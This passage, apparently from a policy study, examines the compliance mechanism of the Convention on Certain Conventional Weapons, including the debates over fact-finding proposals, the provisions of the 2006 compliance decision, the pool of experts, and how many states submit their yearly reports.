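| United States, 2000 | Any party, unless two thirds vote to stop the inquiry | Ten experts, normally on the spot | Request for a remedy, or referral to the Security Council |
| South Africa, 2001 | No inquiry | Nobody | Further consultation |
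| European Union, 2001, on the Article 90 model | Any state that recognises the commission | Fifteen-member commission | Report to the states concerned |
| European Union, 2004 | The state in difficulty, or any other party after consulting it | About ten elected experts, without a right of entry | Advice, action plan or statement of concern; all parties have the last word |
| Chair's draft, 2005 | The same, among accepting states only | Elected committee, without a right of entry | The same, or transfer to a meeting of accepting states |

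### The case for a power to investigate

If one government accuses another of scattering mines that do not destroy themselves, a consultation clause lets the accused government reply that its mines meet the standard, and the exchange may end there. The accuser's evidence may come from spies it cannot expose, and other countries have good reason to distrust what an army claims about its enemy. Without evidence of their own, those countries are likely to do nothing, and a government that expects this has little to fear from being caught.

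Independent experts could break the deadlock by digging up some of the mines, reading the labels and examining the fuses. The EU argued that the parties should establish facts collectively for the sake of the convention's effectiveness and credibility. Even if an inquiry could not decide whether an attack was excessive, it could establish which weapon the army had used and where, which might remove the accused government's easiest denial.

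Investigators could also help a government that an enemy has falsely accused. Stories of burned villages can spread without any treaty procedure. The accused government can invite journalists or UN officials to look, but the CCW offers no agreed procedure for clearing its name. A government confident of its own conduct could therefore gain from an inquiry, particularly if its enemy controls more of the news.

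A standing procedure also makes it politically harder for a state to refuse experts. Without an obligation to admit them, a government can turn them away and cite sovereignty without much embarrassment. A state that had accepted the American annex would have had to receive the team or explain which exception applied, and other parties could have drawn their own conclusions from the explanation.

Several participants wanted a strong compliance mechanism without committing to a particular design. The UN Secretary-General hoped for one that was effective, flexible and transparent (United Nations, *Adopt Decision to Hold Third Review Conference in 2006*, 2005). The Swiss delegate said at the 2006 conference that his country had repeatedly argued for an effective and binding solution (CCW Third Review Conference, *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting*, 2007).

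The argument depends on other states acting on a finding that they would not act on otherwise.

### The case for consultation alone

There is also a good case for consultation, based partly on what the protocols regulate rather than on any government's interests. Battlefield use leaves witnesses and wreckage, so inspectors would add less than they do against secret stockpiles, which the CCW mostly does not regulate. No delegation made this argument in the opening debate of November 2006.

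This argument is convincing for an air raid on a town, which thousands of people see. It is weaker for the limits on how long mines stay active, because a villager cannot tell a faulty self-destruct mechanism from a missing one. It is weaker still for a secret sale of blinding lasers.

Armies may also have their own reasons for enforcing the rules. The convention binds its parties in their dealings with one another, and a commander who burns enemy villages can expect the enemy to retaliate in kind. Military courts can demand orders and radio logs and question soldiers under oath, which gives them evidence of what a commander knew and intended that a visiting expert would seldom see. Nobody made this argument in the 2006 debate either. The argument holds between two disciplined armies of similar strength, each able to retaliate, but fails when a government orders the breach or its enemy has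 no comparable weapons.

The logic of reciprocity is even weaker in wars against armed groups. Israel's delegate complained, in the CCW Third Review Conference's *Summary Record of the 2nd Meeting* (2006), that states tried to show restraint while Hezbollah had used civilians as shields and civilian buildings as launch sites in Lebanon that summer. He warned against adding provisions that might give such groups further immunity. He was speaking about the convention's future in general, but his warning has some force against fact-finding, because a government has to answer a complaint and an armed group can ignore it. An inquiry could still examine both sides' conduct, so the objection is to a one-sided procedure rather than to investigation itself.

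The risk to military secrets is easier to trace in the records. Pakistan wanted any mechanism to be "optional, non-intrusive and impartial", and Brazil also asked for a non-intrusive mechanism. In the separate debate about new limits on anti-vehicle mines, Pakistan called undetectable and long-lived mines critically important to some countries' defences, and Russia said it relied largely on anti-vehicle mines for its own defence. Experts who inspected a border minefield would learn its layout and how to detect it. Even if they had no intention of passing this on, the army that laid the mines would have to trust ten foreigners with the weak points of its defences. The safeguards in the American plan suggest the United States took this risk seriously when it proposed inspections.

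Israel and Russia expressed the clearest concern about political abuse. Israel supported applying the mines protocol's compliance rules to the whole convention because those rules left less room to use humanitarian concerns for other political purposes. Russia wanted assurances that even the proposed pool of experts, a list of specialists who could advise governments, would not politicise the issues or create unjustified costs. Brazil insisted that only the parties could decide what their obligations meant.

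A country could abuse a fact-finding procedure without lying, for example by filing an accurate complaint about its rival every year and never mentioning its ally's similar conduct. Filing a complaint takes little effort, but an inquiry may bring the accused months of bad publicity, so even an honest procedure could be used to harm a rival. Governments that fight often or have many enemies would bear more of this burden than others.

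Pakistan urged the parties to avoid additions and amendments that would slow the effort to bring more countries into the convention, which then had 100 parties. This may be the most serious objection, given how many military powers had joined on the existing terms. An inspection rule that drove away a few of them, or discouraged others from joining, would subject the remaining parties to closer scrutiny but leave fewer armies under the rules.

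China favoured a mechanism for the whole convention based on the mines protocol, which it considered the most realistic and feasible solution. Russia still supported the South African proposal. Cuba wanted any decision to stay within the existing mechanism, and Australia had always favoured a low-cost mechanism modelled on the mines protocol. Australia's position shows that a government could prefer consultation without being hostile to arms control.

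### The European Union's answers

The EU's 2004 paper anticipated most of these concerns. In 2005 the EU added a memorandum, *Responses to Certain Concerns regarding a Possible Compliance Mechanism under CCW*, which answers some objections better than others.

Cost was the easiest issue to deal with. A committee of ten experts that met only when it had a case would have cost little compared with the convention's regular conferences, and almost nothing if no one used it. The EU also wanted the committee to be economical and had asked in 2003 that any mechanism build on existing meetings and reports.

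To prevent abuse, the EU proposed requiring a complainant to talk to the accused state first and support its case with information, and letting the committee dismiss trivial or baseless complaints. These steps would probably stop most propaganda, but a country could still pursue only its rivals, because a selective complaint can be well founded. The EU also insisted that the procedure was non-confrontational and non-political, a way of looking after a shared interest rather than a dispute. That description is plausible when a state reports its own trouble with old mines, but not when one state accuses another's air force of attacking civilians.

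To reassure governments further, the EU left the final decision to the Meeting of States Parties. This kept the parties in control, as Brazil would later demand, but moved the politics from the committee to the meeting. If the parties followed their practice of consensus, an accused government could block any measure against itself, even if all ten experts had found it at fault. The other parties would still receive the committee's report, so the procedure could expose a breach but not remedy it.

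The 2004 design fully answered the objection about secrecy by giving the committee no right to visit anything. But the committee would then have had to rely on governments, aid workers and journalists for its facts. Its judgment, backed by the authority of its ten impartial members, would have had some value where the evidence was public and governments disagreed about what it proved. It would have helped little with a minefield that no outsider could reach.

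Only the chair's 2005 proposal addressed the concern about membership, by making the committee optional, which the EU had not proposed in 2004. Reluctant states can ignore an optional committee, so it does not drive them away, but it also has no power over them.

By the end of 2005, the parties were discussing something more modest than an investigative committee. UN Geneva (2005) reported that the expert group's November session had focused on strengthening the existing compliance mechanism. The committee proposal seems to have been losing support before the final year of negotiations.

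### Amendment or decision

The parties still had to choose between amending the convention and having the Review Conference adopt a decision that left the treaty unchanged. In his 2005 paper, Markotić summarised the UN Legal Counsel's opinion as meaning that an amendment seemed the most appropriate way to introduce a compliance mechanism, and added that the final choice belonged to the parties.

An amendment would have created treaty obligations only for states that accepted it through their own constitutional procedures, which in the United States would have required the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The parties had amended Article 1 in December 2001 to cover civil wars, and that amendment did not enter into force until May 2004. By December 2005, only 44 of the 100 parties had ratified it, according to the UN's account of that year's meeting. A compliance amendment that moved at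 the same speed would have entered into force in the spring of 2009, with many parties still outside it.

A decision, by contrast, could take effect for everybody as soon as the conference adopted it, but a state that ignored it would not normally be breaking a treaty.

The United States had earlier proposed sending ten experts to inspect minefields. In the first half of 2006, it submitted a paper titled *Alternative Approach to Promoting Compliance with the Convention and its Annexed Protocols*, which offered an alternative to the amendment under discussion. The change in American policy extended beyond the CCW. A new administration had taken office in January 2001, and that July it had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. In the opening debate of the 2006 Review Conference, the American delegate did not mention compliance.

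The American paper did not immediately settle the question of form. In August, the president-designate of the conference, Ambassador François Rivasseau of France, issued a new text, *Proposal of Amendment to the Convention* (2006), which provided for a pool of experts in place of the chair's investigative committee.

In October, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the President-Designate on the Issue of Compliance* (2006) listed four points still in dispute: the choice between an amendment and a decision, and the paragraphs on the pool of experts, the selection of its members and the circulation of a report. Rivasseau and Markotić, who was still leading the consultations, judged that the parties could agree on a decision more easily than on an amendment. They also advised that it would be impossible to broaden the experts' mandate or to restrict the circulation of the report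 any further. Apparently some governments found the text too weak and others found it too strong.

On 30 October, the president-designate circulated the text again as a *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006). When the conference opened a week later, India supported the decision because amending the convention again would be difficult. Russia noted with satisfaction that the draft was essentially a matter of policy. Switzerland acknowledged that most states seemed to prefer a political solution. Mexico called the draft a first step and wanted work to continue after the conference.

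The EU, which had spent five years arguing for a second level of fact-finding, welcomed the president's proposal. No speaker in the opening debate asked for the Compliance Committee back, and the conference adopted the decision before it closed on 17 November.

The loss of treaty status probably mattered less for reporting than for punishment. The mines protocol legally requires yearly reports, but more than a third of its parties sent none in 2025. The draft amendments of 2005, however, would have obliged every state that accepted them to punish people who wilfully killed civilians in breach of any protocol, including the one on incendiary weapons. A conference decision can urge governments to do that but leaves them more discretion. India used this discretion on the opening day, when it told the conference that it would take the steps in one paragraph of the draft "only wherever necessary".

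## What the 2006 compliance decision provides

The decision of 17 November 2006 has eighteen short paragraphs. Part I covers how the parties work together by consulting, meeting and sending reports. Part II covers what each government does at home and creates a pool of experts that governments can ask for advice. The decision applies to the convention and all its protocols, so the rules on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and undetectable fragments came under a consultation clause for the first time.

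### From draft to adopted text

The draft of 30 October changed twice before the conference adopted it. Amendments dated 16 November, in the CCW Third Review Conference's *Projet de décision relative au respect des dispositions* (2006), altered eleven paragraphs. According to the CCW Third Review Conference's *Report of Main Committee I* (2006), the committee dealing with compliance agreed that day on the whole text except paragraph 15, which covers who may read an expert's report.

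The next afternoon the conference adopted the draft and the written amendments "as orally amended", without objection. The CCW Third Review Conference's *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) does not list the oral changes, but they probably concerned mainly paragraph 15, the only one still open. The Indian ambassador, who chaired the drafting committee, said that the committee had run out of time to meet and that he had sent the secretariat a handwritten text.

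| Paragraph | Draft, 30 October | Amendment, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| 1, consultation | Through "other appropriate international procedures", among other routes | Through other international procedures that are "freely chosen" |
| 7, national measures | All appropriate steps, including legislation | Adds "as appropriate" |
| 10, nominating experts | One expert per "field of application" of the protocols | One expert per protocol |
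| 12, asking for help | About a party's own obligations | Same limit |
| 13, choosing experts | Secretary-General chooses in consultation with the state concerned | Adds that he does so at that state's request |
| 14, experts' status | Personal capacity, under terms of reference | Personal capacity, with no mention of terms of reference |
| 15, the experts' report | Any party may have it on request | Left for further talks |

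### Consultation and meetings

Paragraph 1 repeats the mines protocol's consultation clause with one change of wording. The October draft kept the protocol's phrase "other appropriate international procedures", but the French amendment replaces "appropriate" with "librement choisies", or freely chosen. The English summary of the decision in UNODA's *CCW Compliance Mechanism* has "other voluntary international procedures". Since the French and English wordings have similar meanings, the conference almost certainly adopted "voluntary".

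Changing "appropriate" to "voluntary" makes little practical difference, because a state never has to accept an international court or inquiry it has not consented to. But under the older wording, a party could have argued that an inquiry was the appropriate procedure after a town was burned, and that a government refusing one was failing to cooperate. Under the new wording, a government can decline without giving a reason. The older wording still applies to mines, because under paragraph 18 the decision complements the compliance rules in the protocols and does not replace them.

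Paragraph 2 asked the Secretary-General to convene a meeting of the parties within a year, alongside their other meetings. Later meetings "could be held as agreed", which is weaker than the yearly conference that the mines protocol guarantees. The work of these meetings includes:

- reviewing the operation and status of the convention and its protocols
- considering matters that arise from the parties' reports
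- preparing the next Review Conference
- considering international cooperation and assistance
- considering and undertaking any additional actions needed to achieve the convention's objectives

Taken literally, the last item would allow a meeting to send investigators to a battlefield, but only if the parties agreed by consensus, including the party under suspicion.

Under paragraph 3, the 2006 conference's rules also determine who may take part in the meetings. The conference had admitted nineteen countries outside the convention as observers under those rules, and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch attended and spoke. An accused government therefore has to answer in front of outsiders as well as its fellow parties.

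### Five things to report

Paragraph 5 provides for the compliance reports, which the Secretary-General circulates to all parties before each meeting. It lists the same subjects as the mines protocol, except for mine clearance. The remaining subjects are dissemination of the rules, technical requirements, legislation, technical cooperation and assistance, and other relevant matters. As under the mines protocol, a government can report on any one of them and omit the rest.

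The list suits mines better than the other weapons. Protocol III sets no technical standards for incendiary weapons, so an air force with a large stock of firebombs has little to enter under technical requirements. No heading covers whether the armed forces used a weapon during the year, where, or against whom.

The parties added standard forms and a summary sheet in 2007, according to the *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024) by the CCW Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat. The Fourth Review Conference, in 2011, set an annual deadline of 31 March and told the chair of the annual meetings to encourage more states to report. UNODA publishes the reports in an online database unless the reporting state objects. UNODA's guide to filling in the forms has no legal status, and each government may modify it to suit its needs.

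### Laws, penalties and training

Paragraphs 7 to 9 extend the domestic duties in Article 14 of the mines protocol to the whole convention, in slightly looser terms. The November amendment added "as appropriate" to paragraph 7's duty to prevent and suppress violations.

Paragraph 8 repeats the mines protocol's clause on penal sanctions for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians, but adds the words "where necessary". A government that considers its existing criminal code sufficient can therefore leave it unchanged. This may be reasonable, because most codes already punish murder.

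The limitation to civilians matters more here than it did for mines, because Protocols I and IV mainly protect soldiers from fragments that surgeons cannot find and from lasers that blind. Paragraph 8 would not cover an officer who deliberately blinded an enemy platoon with a forbidden laser, or a pilot who burned down a town after its inhabitants had fled. The general duty in paragraph 7 to suppress violations would still cover both, but it leaves the choice of measures to the government.

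Paragraph 9 adds operating procedures and training to the military instruction that Article 6 of the convention already required. Operating procedures are useful for incendiary weapons because whether an attack is lawful depends on how the weapon is delivered and how near civilians are, and a pilot needs to know the rules on both before taking off.

### The pool of experts

The pool of experts is the only new institution the decision created, and it looks a little like the committees that governments had been proposing since 1980. Each party may nominate one expert for each protocol, so with 100 parties and five protocols, the list could have held up to 500 names. The experts must have a reputation for impartiality and recognised technical, legal or other competence. The Secretary-General keeps the list and sends it to the parties.

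When a party asks for help, the Secretary-General selects one or more experts from the list in consultation with that party. He is to give particular weight to their competence and to a fair geographical spread. The requesting state pays the costs unless donors do. The experts act as individuals, not for their governments, and report their views and any recommendations to the requesting state and the Secretary-General.

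The last point in dispute was who else could see the report. Under the October draft, any party could get a copy by asking the Secretary-General. That would have given a government worried about its own old mines a good reason not to request help, since a hostile neighbour could read what the experts had found wrong with them. Other governments presumably wanted to know what advice a fellow party had received on obligations owed to all of them. The record of the closing session does not show how the parties settled this.

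Paragraph 12 matters far more for enforcement. It lets a party seek the experts' help over concerns about "its own legal obligations". The November amendment reworded the paragraph but kept this limit ("ses propres obligations juridiques" in the French), and the committee approved it that day. Under paragraphs 12 and 13 together, the request has to come from the state whose conduct is in question, and that state is consulted on who will examine it. UNODA's looser summary describes assistance on request with concerns about "the States Parties' legal obligations", which might wrongly suggest that one state could ask about another.

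This limit does not follow from having governments nominate the experts. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes a standing list of experts and laboratories, also nominated by states, and the listed experts can join a team that investigates an alleged attack. The CCW's pool differs in who can put the experts to work and on what question.

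### The legal weight of a decision

Governments adopted a decision instead of an amendment, so they made a promise to one another without ratifying anything. Under paragraph 18, the decision applied to all parties at once.

Parts of the decision work well enough without legal force. The parties can call a meeting, create a list of names and ask the Secretary-General to maintain it, because these concern how they run their own affairs. But a government that never sends a compliance report, or never reviews its criminal law, falls short of what the other parties expect without breaking the treaty, so they have no legal claim against it. UNODA's summary says the mechanism "requires" parties to submit information, which is stronger than the "will provide" of the October draft.

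The amendments suggest that delegations paid attention to whether the wording created legal duties. The amendments to paragraphs 3, 9 and 17 changed the English text but not the French. In the English draft, all three paragraphs contain "shall", the usual verb for a legal duty in treaties. The drafters most likely replaced it with "will" or something similar, since French can use the same present tense for both.

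A decision still has some legal effect. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties on its interpretation or application. A lawyer could therefore cite paragraph 9 as evidence of what the parties think military instruction under Article 6 involves. The decision also does not weaken any existing duty. A party to the mines protocol must still provide for penal sanctions under Article 14, and a government that bombs civilians with incendiaries still breaks Protocol III.

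### A complaint about a burned town

Suppose states A and B are at war, and on 1 June aircraft from B drop what A believes are incendiary bombs on one of A's towns. A has photographs, patients with burns and some bomb casings as evidence. A can base its complaint on Protocol III only if both states have accepted that protocol, and in March 2025 eleven of the convention's 128 parties had not accepted it.

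**A asks for consultations under paragraph 1.** It writes to B, probably through a neutral embassy. B has undertaken to consult, so it replies, but there is no deadline and the reply may take several months. B may answer that the aircraft dropped smoke munitions, that a fuel depot caught fire, or that its air force is looking into the matter. A then approaches the Secretary-General, who can pass on questions and urge B to respond, but the decision gives the Secretary-General no power to investigate. A proposes that the International Fact-Finding Commission examine the town. B can refuse unless it has already accepted the commission's authority over such cases, and the decision supports that refusal because the procedure has to be voluntary.

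**A raises the raid at the parties' next meeting.** The CCW usually meets in November, five months after the attack. B can dispute the agenda, and disputes over procedure have stopped the parties from reviewing implementation before. If the meeting goes ahead normally, B cannot prevent A from describing the raid or a campaign group from showing photographs of the casings. A then proposes, as one of the "additional actions" in paragraph 4, that the meeting send experts to the town. B objects, and without consensus the meeting can neither send the experts nor issue a statement naming B.

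**A uses the reports.** By the following 31 March, B may file a report on its training courses that leaves out the raid, or it may file nothing. But paragraph 5 does not prevent A from describing the raid in its own report under "other relevant matters", and the Secretary-General circulates reports to all parties. The next meeting, seventeen months after the attack, could then consider the accusation as a matter arising from the reports. B can again deny the charge and block any conclusion.

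**A looks to national courts.** Under paragraphs 7 and 8, B is supposed to suppress the violation and punish a pilot who wilfully killed civilians. B may do so if the pilot acted against orders, but its prosecutors are unlikely to act if its government ordered the raid. Paragraph 7 also covers violations on territory that A controls, so A can examine the craters, question survivors and try the pilot if it captures him. This would finally produce an investigation of the town, but other governments will discount its findings because A is also the accuser.

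**A turns to the pool of experts.** A may ask only about its own obligations, and the question here concerns B's. If B had scattered mines, A might get around this by pointing out that Article 14 of the mines protocol legally obliges it to suppress violations on its own territory, and asking the experts to help it do so by identifying the mines. That would stretch the purpose of the pool, and a cautious Secretary-General might decline to choose an expert. The argument is weaker for firebombs, because Protocol III contains no duty to suppress violations and the duty in the 2006 decision is not legally binding.

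B, however, can ask the experts about its own raid at any time, though it has no reason to if it is guilty. If it is innocent, an expert report might help clear its name, but A would probably reject the result because B would have paid for the inquiry and been consulted on who conducted it.

No one rules on the complaint. The procedure ends when A gives up or takes the matter elsewhere, for example to the UN Security Council, which it could have done without the decision. In the inequality G > p × C, p, the chance that others detect the raid, is about what it was before, and C grows by some public embarrassment for B in Geneva. If A were a third country with no access to the town, it could not even gather evidence on the ground.

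### The case for helping willing states

The mechanism makes much more sense as a service for governments that want to comply. Many of the duties are technical or bureaucratic, and a small defence ministry may not know whether its old mines meet the detection standard, whether its criminal code covers the acts in paragraph 8, or whether its manuals mention Protocol III. Such a government needs help from an engineer or a lawyer for a few weeks, and nobody has to accuse it of anything.

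The limit to a party's own obligations then becomes an advantage, because a government will show an adviser its failures more readily if no rival can send the same adviser to investigate it. The same need for candour favours giving the requesting state a say in choosing the experts.

Reports can help in a similar way even if no other country reads them closely. An official filling in the form on legislation, for example, may discover that the state has no relevant laws. The ICRC (2013) explained in a background document on compliance systems that reporting has a self-monitoring function, because a state has to gather and analyse its own law and practice to write a report. Reporting also gives other states or expert bodies an opening to discuss improvements.

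The conference also adopted other measures, including a sponsorship programme, with Swiss funding, to help poorer countries take part in the convention's work. Some governments were already working on their own compliance. Argentina announced on the last day that it had just set up a department in its defence ministry to check the ministry's decisions against the laws of war. The American delegate supported this approach, arguing that a treaty's effectiveness can be judged by how seriously states carry out their obligations in good faith.

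This is a good argument for having the pool, but a weaker one for having nothing else. An advisory service can exist alongside an investigative body with separate staff, so protecting candour does not require ruling out inquiries. The draft also weakened that protection by giving any party access to the experts' report. Poor countries, which are the most likely to need advice, have to pay for it or find a donor.

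The better argument for stopping there is political. B, or a government that could imagine being in B's position, had to agree to the text. The choice in November 2006 was probably between this decision and no decision, and paragraph 17 expressly left the parties free to adopt further compliance rules later. When he closed the conference, Rivasseau went further and claimed that the decision had reopened a route blocked since 2001, when negotiations on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention failed. That protocol would have allowed international teams to visit laboratories and investigate suspected attacks. The CCW decision allows experts to visit a country only if its government invites them.

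## Whether states report, and what the reports contain

Most parties do not send the yearly compliance report requested in the 2006 decision, and most of those that do write that little has changed. In 2025 and 2026, procedural disputes also stopped the parties from discussing the reports at their main meetings.

### How many parties send compliance reports

Between January 2007 and August 2024, the CCW Implementation Support Unit received 833 compliance reports. On average, 38% of the parties reported each year, and the share never reached half. About 30 parties a year reported until 2010. The number reporting first passed 50 in 2014, peaked at 60 in 2022, or 48% of the parties, and was 55 in both 2023 and 2024.

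The support unit's analyses date the conference that set the 31 March deadline to 2010 instead of 2011, but its own counts contradict the earlier date. Only 3 reports arrived by 31 March in 2011, compared with 19 in 2012. The unit may have been thinking of the mines protocol, whose parties had already adopted the same deadline for reports from 2011 onwards, according to the United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database*. Many governments still miss the deadline. In 2023, 41 of the 55 compliance reports came on time. In 2024, 30 did according to the text of the unit's analysis, but 24 according to its chart.

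About 40 parties have never sent a compliance report. The figure in the 2024 analysis is 40 of 126 parties in the text and 41 of 127 in a chart, probably because the chart includes a new member. Twenty-six of the 40 were already parties when the mechanism began. Three European states have reported every year.

The support unit sorts the parties by region, and its figures for 2024 add up as follows.

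| Region | Parties | Never reported | Reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 26 | 19 | 3 |
| Americas | 25 | 8 | 7 |
| Asia | 30 | 11 | 12 |
| Europe | 42 | 1 | 32 |
| Oceania | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 40 | 55 |

Three quarters of the European parties reported, compared with about one in nine of the African parties. The gap looks more like a shortage of staff and attention than an attempt to hide something, since there is no reason to think that African governments have more forbidden weapons to conceal than European ones. In many ministries, probably nobody has the job of sending a report. The time it takes to write one is not the main obstacle, because a government with nothing new to report can send a summary sheet.

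UNODA, which houses the support unit, has treated the problem as a lack of capacity. In February 2023 it held a workshop on new reporting guides, which almost forty representatives of 22 parties attended, according to UNODA's *Supporting the implementation of the CCW*. UNODA's *Reporting Workshop on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* describes another, held on 1 March 2024, a month before the deadline, to help governments prepare their reports. The total did not change that year. Four parties reported for the first time in 2023 and one in 2024, so the workshops may have helped a few parties start reporting, but other governments stopped.

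Low reporting also makes a missing report weak evidence of a breach. Suppose that one party in twenty has a breach to hide and that none of these parties report, while 55% of the innocent parties also fail to report. About 57% of all parties would then be silent, which is close to the real share. Just under 9% of the silent parties would have a breach to hide (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.55)), so a missing report would give another government little more reason for suspicion than it had before. If only 5% of innocent parties failed to report, that share would be 51%, and a missing report would be a reason to start asking questions.

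### What compliance reports contain

The support unit's 2024 analysis covers the reports on 2023. It goes through the form heading by heading and does not name the governments.

On training and information, 49 of the 55 reporting parties indicated no change from the year before. The real proportion is probably higher, because five governments had closed their reports to the public and the unit says it used only public ones. Of the remaining 50, one gave no information under this heading. If the 49 all come from the public reports, none of the 50 contained anything new about how the state teaches its soldiers the rules. The reports contain a general assurance that military courses include the CCW, sometimes with a note on teaching civilians about the danger of mines.

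Forty-four parties reported no change in legislation and two gave no update. The few new measures included national mine clearance programmes and standards, an order on civilian explosives and control lists for goods with both civilian and military uses. Three of these measures also appear as new, in nearly the same words, in the CCW Implementation Support Unit's analysis of the previous year's reports. Either some governments reported the same measures twice or the unit reused its own text. The earlier analysis also lists new laws on unlicensed firearms, terrorism and money laundering, which have little to do with incendiary weapons or blinding lasers.

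Under technical requirements, several parties in 2024 described training on unexploded munitions, and the others had nothing new to add. Under "other relevant matters", governments wrote about munitions they had cleared and destroyed, research on clearance methods, and their contributions to the talks on autonomous weapons.

A few entries bear more directly on compliance. One government had given its arms-trading companies a guide to the items and activities that the CCW prohibits, a sensible way to prevent unlawful sales of mines or lasers. Another was teaching its soldiers the landmine rules through a distance-learning course.

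A country can leave an entry unchanged in good faith, since its criminal code and training syllabus may stay the same for ten years and readers can find the details in an earlier report. Together, the reports can therefore serve as a library of national laws and manuals for governments drafting their own. They are a poor source on what armies did during the year. Neither analysis mentions an alleged breach, an investigation, a soldier on trial or a complaint about another party, although they cover 2022 and 2023, when two parties to the convention were fighting each other in Ukraine. Individual reports may contain such entries, since a secretariat that works for all the parties has good reason to leave accusations out of a short summary.

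Nobody has the job of checking what governments report. According to the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Rapport de l’Unité d’appui à l’application* (2025), the unit has two posts. The two officials prepare the meetings of the convention and of two protocols, serve the group on autonomous weapons, chase unpaid contributions and send reminders about reports. The short analyses of the reports are a recent addition, requested by the convention's officeholders in 2022 and funded by voluntary donations.

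### Whether a treaty duty makes the difference

Governments are more likely to send the mine report, which is a treaty duty, than the compliance report, which is not, as we would expect if legal duty matters. The United Nations record of the November 2025 mine conference lists reports from 68 of 107 parties, or 64%, compared with 44% for compliance reports the year before. According to the dates in that record, 46 of the 68 reports arrived by 31 March. Spain's arrived five days before the conference that was due to consider it.

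Most of the large military powers in the protocol reported, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. South Africa, which had proposed in 2001 to copy the protocol's reporting duty into the convention, was among the 39 parties that sent nothing. Six governments, including Argentina and Chile, sent only a summary sheet with no form attached, so they reported no changes.

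The reporting requirement under Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, falls somewhere between a duty in the treaty text and a decision by the parties. Article 10 makes national reporting a subject for the parties' conferences, and the first conference decided what the reports should cover. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Protocol V National Annual Reports Analysis* (2023) counts 764 reports since 2008 and gives an average reporting rate of 59%. Eighteen parties had reported every year, and 24 had never reported.

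| Type of report | Basis | Latest year counted | Average over the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance reports | Conference decision, 2006 | 55 of 126, 2024 (44%) | 38% since 2007 |
| Amended Protocol II | Article 13 of the protocol | 68 of 107, 2025 (64%) | About 55% since 2006 |
| Protocol V | Article 10 and a conference decision | 46 of 97, 2023 (47%) | 59% since 2008 |

The average for the mines protocol is a rough calculation that compares the 1,066 mine reports in the UN database in March 2025 with the protocol's membership in each year since 2006.

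The table suggests that legal obligations alone don't explain how often states report. Protocol V has had a slightly higher average reporting rate than the mines protocol, although it states the duty to report less firmly. Its rate also fell from 28 of 36 parties in 2008 to 46 of 97 in 2023, when it was only about three percentage points above the rate for compliance reports. The first states to join were probably the keenest, and later members brought the average down. A government's interest in the subject seems to matter at least as much as the wording of its obligation.

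Differences in membership cannot fully explain the gap in reporting, however. Even if all 55 governments that sent a compliance report in 2024 belonged to the mines protocol, they would make up only 51% of its 107 parties, whereas 64% of them sent a mine report the following year. Unless reporting jumped between the two years, at least a dozen governments send the mine report and skip the compliance report. The two forms cover much the same information and are due on the same day, and the same ministry usually handles both. The remaining gap is the best evidence in the figures that a treaty duty to report has some effect.

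The comparison is still not conclusive, because the two reports differ in other ways. Governments had been sending the mine report for years before the first compliance report was due, and habit strongly influences what ministries do. Countries with contaminated land can also use the mine report's clearance form to show donors how much work remains, a benefit the compliance report does not offer.

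A binding duty does not guarantee reports. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, requires its parties to report their imports and exports every year. Nijs (2025) found in *Status of Reporting* that 64% of the 113 parties that owed a report for 2024 had sent one by late August 2025, almost three months after the deadline. That is the same share as for the mines protocol. In both treaties, more than a third of governments ignored a legal obligation that is easy to meet, presumably because nothing happens to those that ignore it. Turning the 2006 decision into an amendment might have raised reporting by ten or twenty percentage points, but it would not have made reporting near-universal.

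### Reports from countries at war

Protocol V reports contain more hard information than compliance reports, because their first form covers clearance. Governments listed contaminated areas, the types of munitions found and the number destroyed. One reported sixteen accidents with unexploded munitions in 2022, which killed or injured twenty people, eight of them children. Another counted 399 terrorist attacks with improvised bombs and wanted other parties to distinguish these from remnants of war.

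These figures describe the harm that munitions do on a government's own territory. They help deminers and donors, and might help someone already investigating a war, but they do not show what the reporting government's own forces fired or where. Reports under Protocol V are supposed to cover the recording of munitions, but most governments described their procedures, and some referred only to exercises on marked ranges. Of the 46 reports, more than half had nothing new on protecting civilians from explosive remnants, and 31 had nothing new on protecting aid workers.

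The mines protocol raises the same difficulty more sharply because Russia and Ukraine, which are at war with each other, are both parties to it. Both reported in 2025, Ukraine on 12 March and Russia on 31 March, the day of the deadline. Unlike South Korea, both used the standard form and allowed the other parties to read their reports. By the usual measures of reporting, they are model members. But the form has no heading for the mines an army has laid, so a government can complete it on time every year without mentioning a minefield, and punctual reporting is therefore almost no evidence about conduct in a war.

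A different form could include questions about the mines a state has laid. Armies at war would have a military reason not to answer, because the location of a minefield is valuable to the enemy. Totals by type of mine would reveal less, and even a false total would commit a government to a claim that deminers could compare with what they later dug up.

### The pool of experts

The pool of experts also depends on governments to use it, and the support unit's documents show no sign that any has. The unit's analyses of 2023 and 2024 do not mention the pool. Its account of its work from September 2024 to September 2025 describes reminder letters, training, help with reports and travel grants for delegates, but no request for an expert.

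The pool may still have been used, since a discreet request might have left no public trace. These documents also do not show whether governments ever nominated enough people to make a working list. But if the pool had been in active use, it would probably have appeared somewhere in the unit's paperwork, if only as something that took up the unit's time.

Governments also have easier ways to get help. In 2009, three years after creating the pool of experts, the parties created the support unit, which advises any party that asks on carrying out the convention. A small defence ministry can write to Geneva instead of asking the Secretary-General to choose an expert and then paying for one. If governments have turned to the unit for this reason, they did need an advisory service, but in a different form from the pool. The disuse of the pool would then be harmless, though it would also mean that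 the only new institution of 2006 has added nothing to the parties' knowledge of one another's conduct.

### Meetings without a review

Reports are supposed to lead to discussion. In 2023 the parties' annual meeting stressed the importance of compliance and repeated the call for reports, which is roughly what the mechanism produces when it works. In 2025 it could not produce even a statement of that kind.

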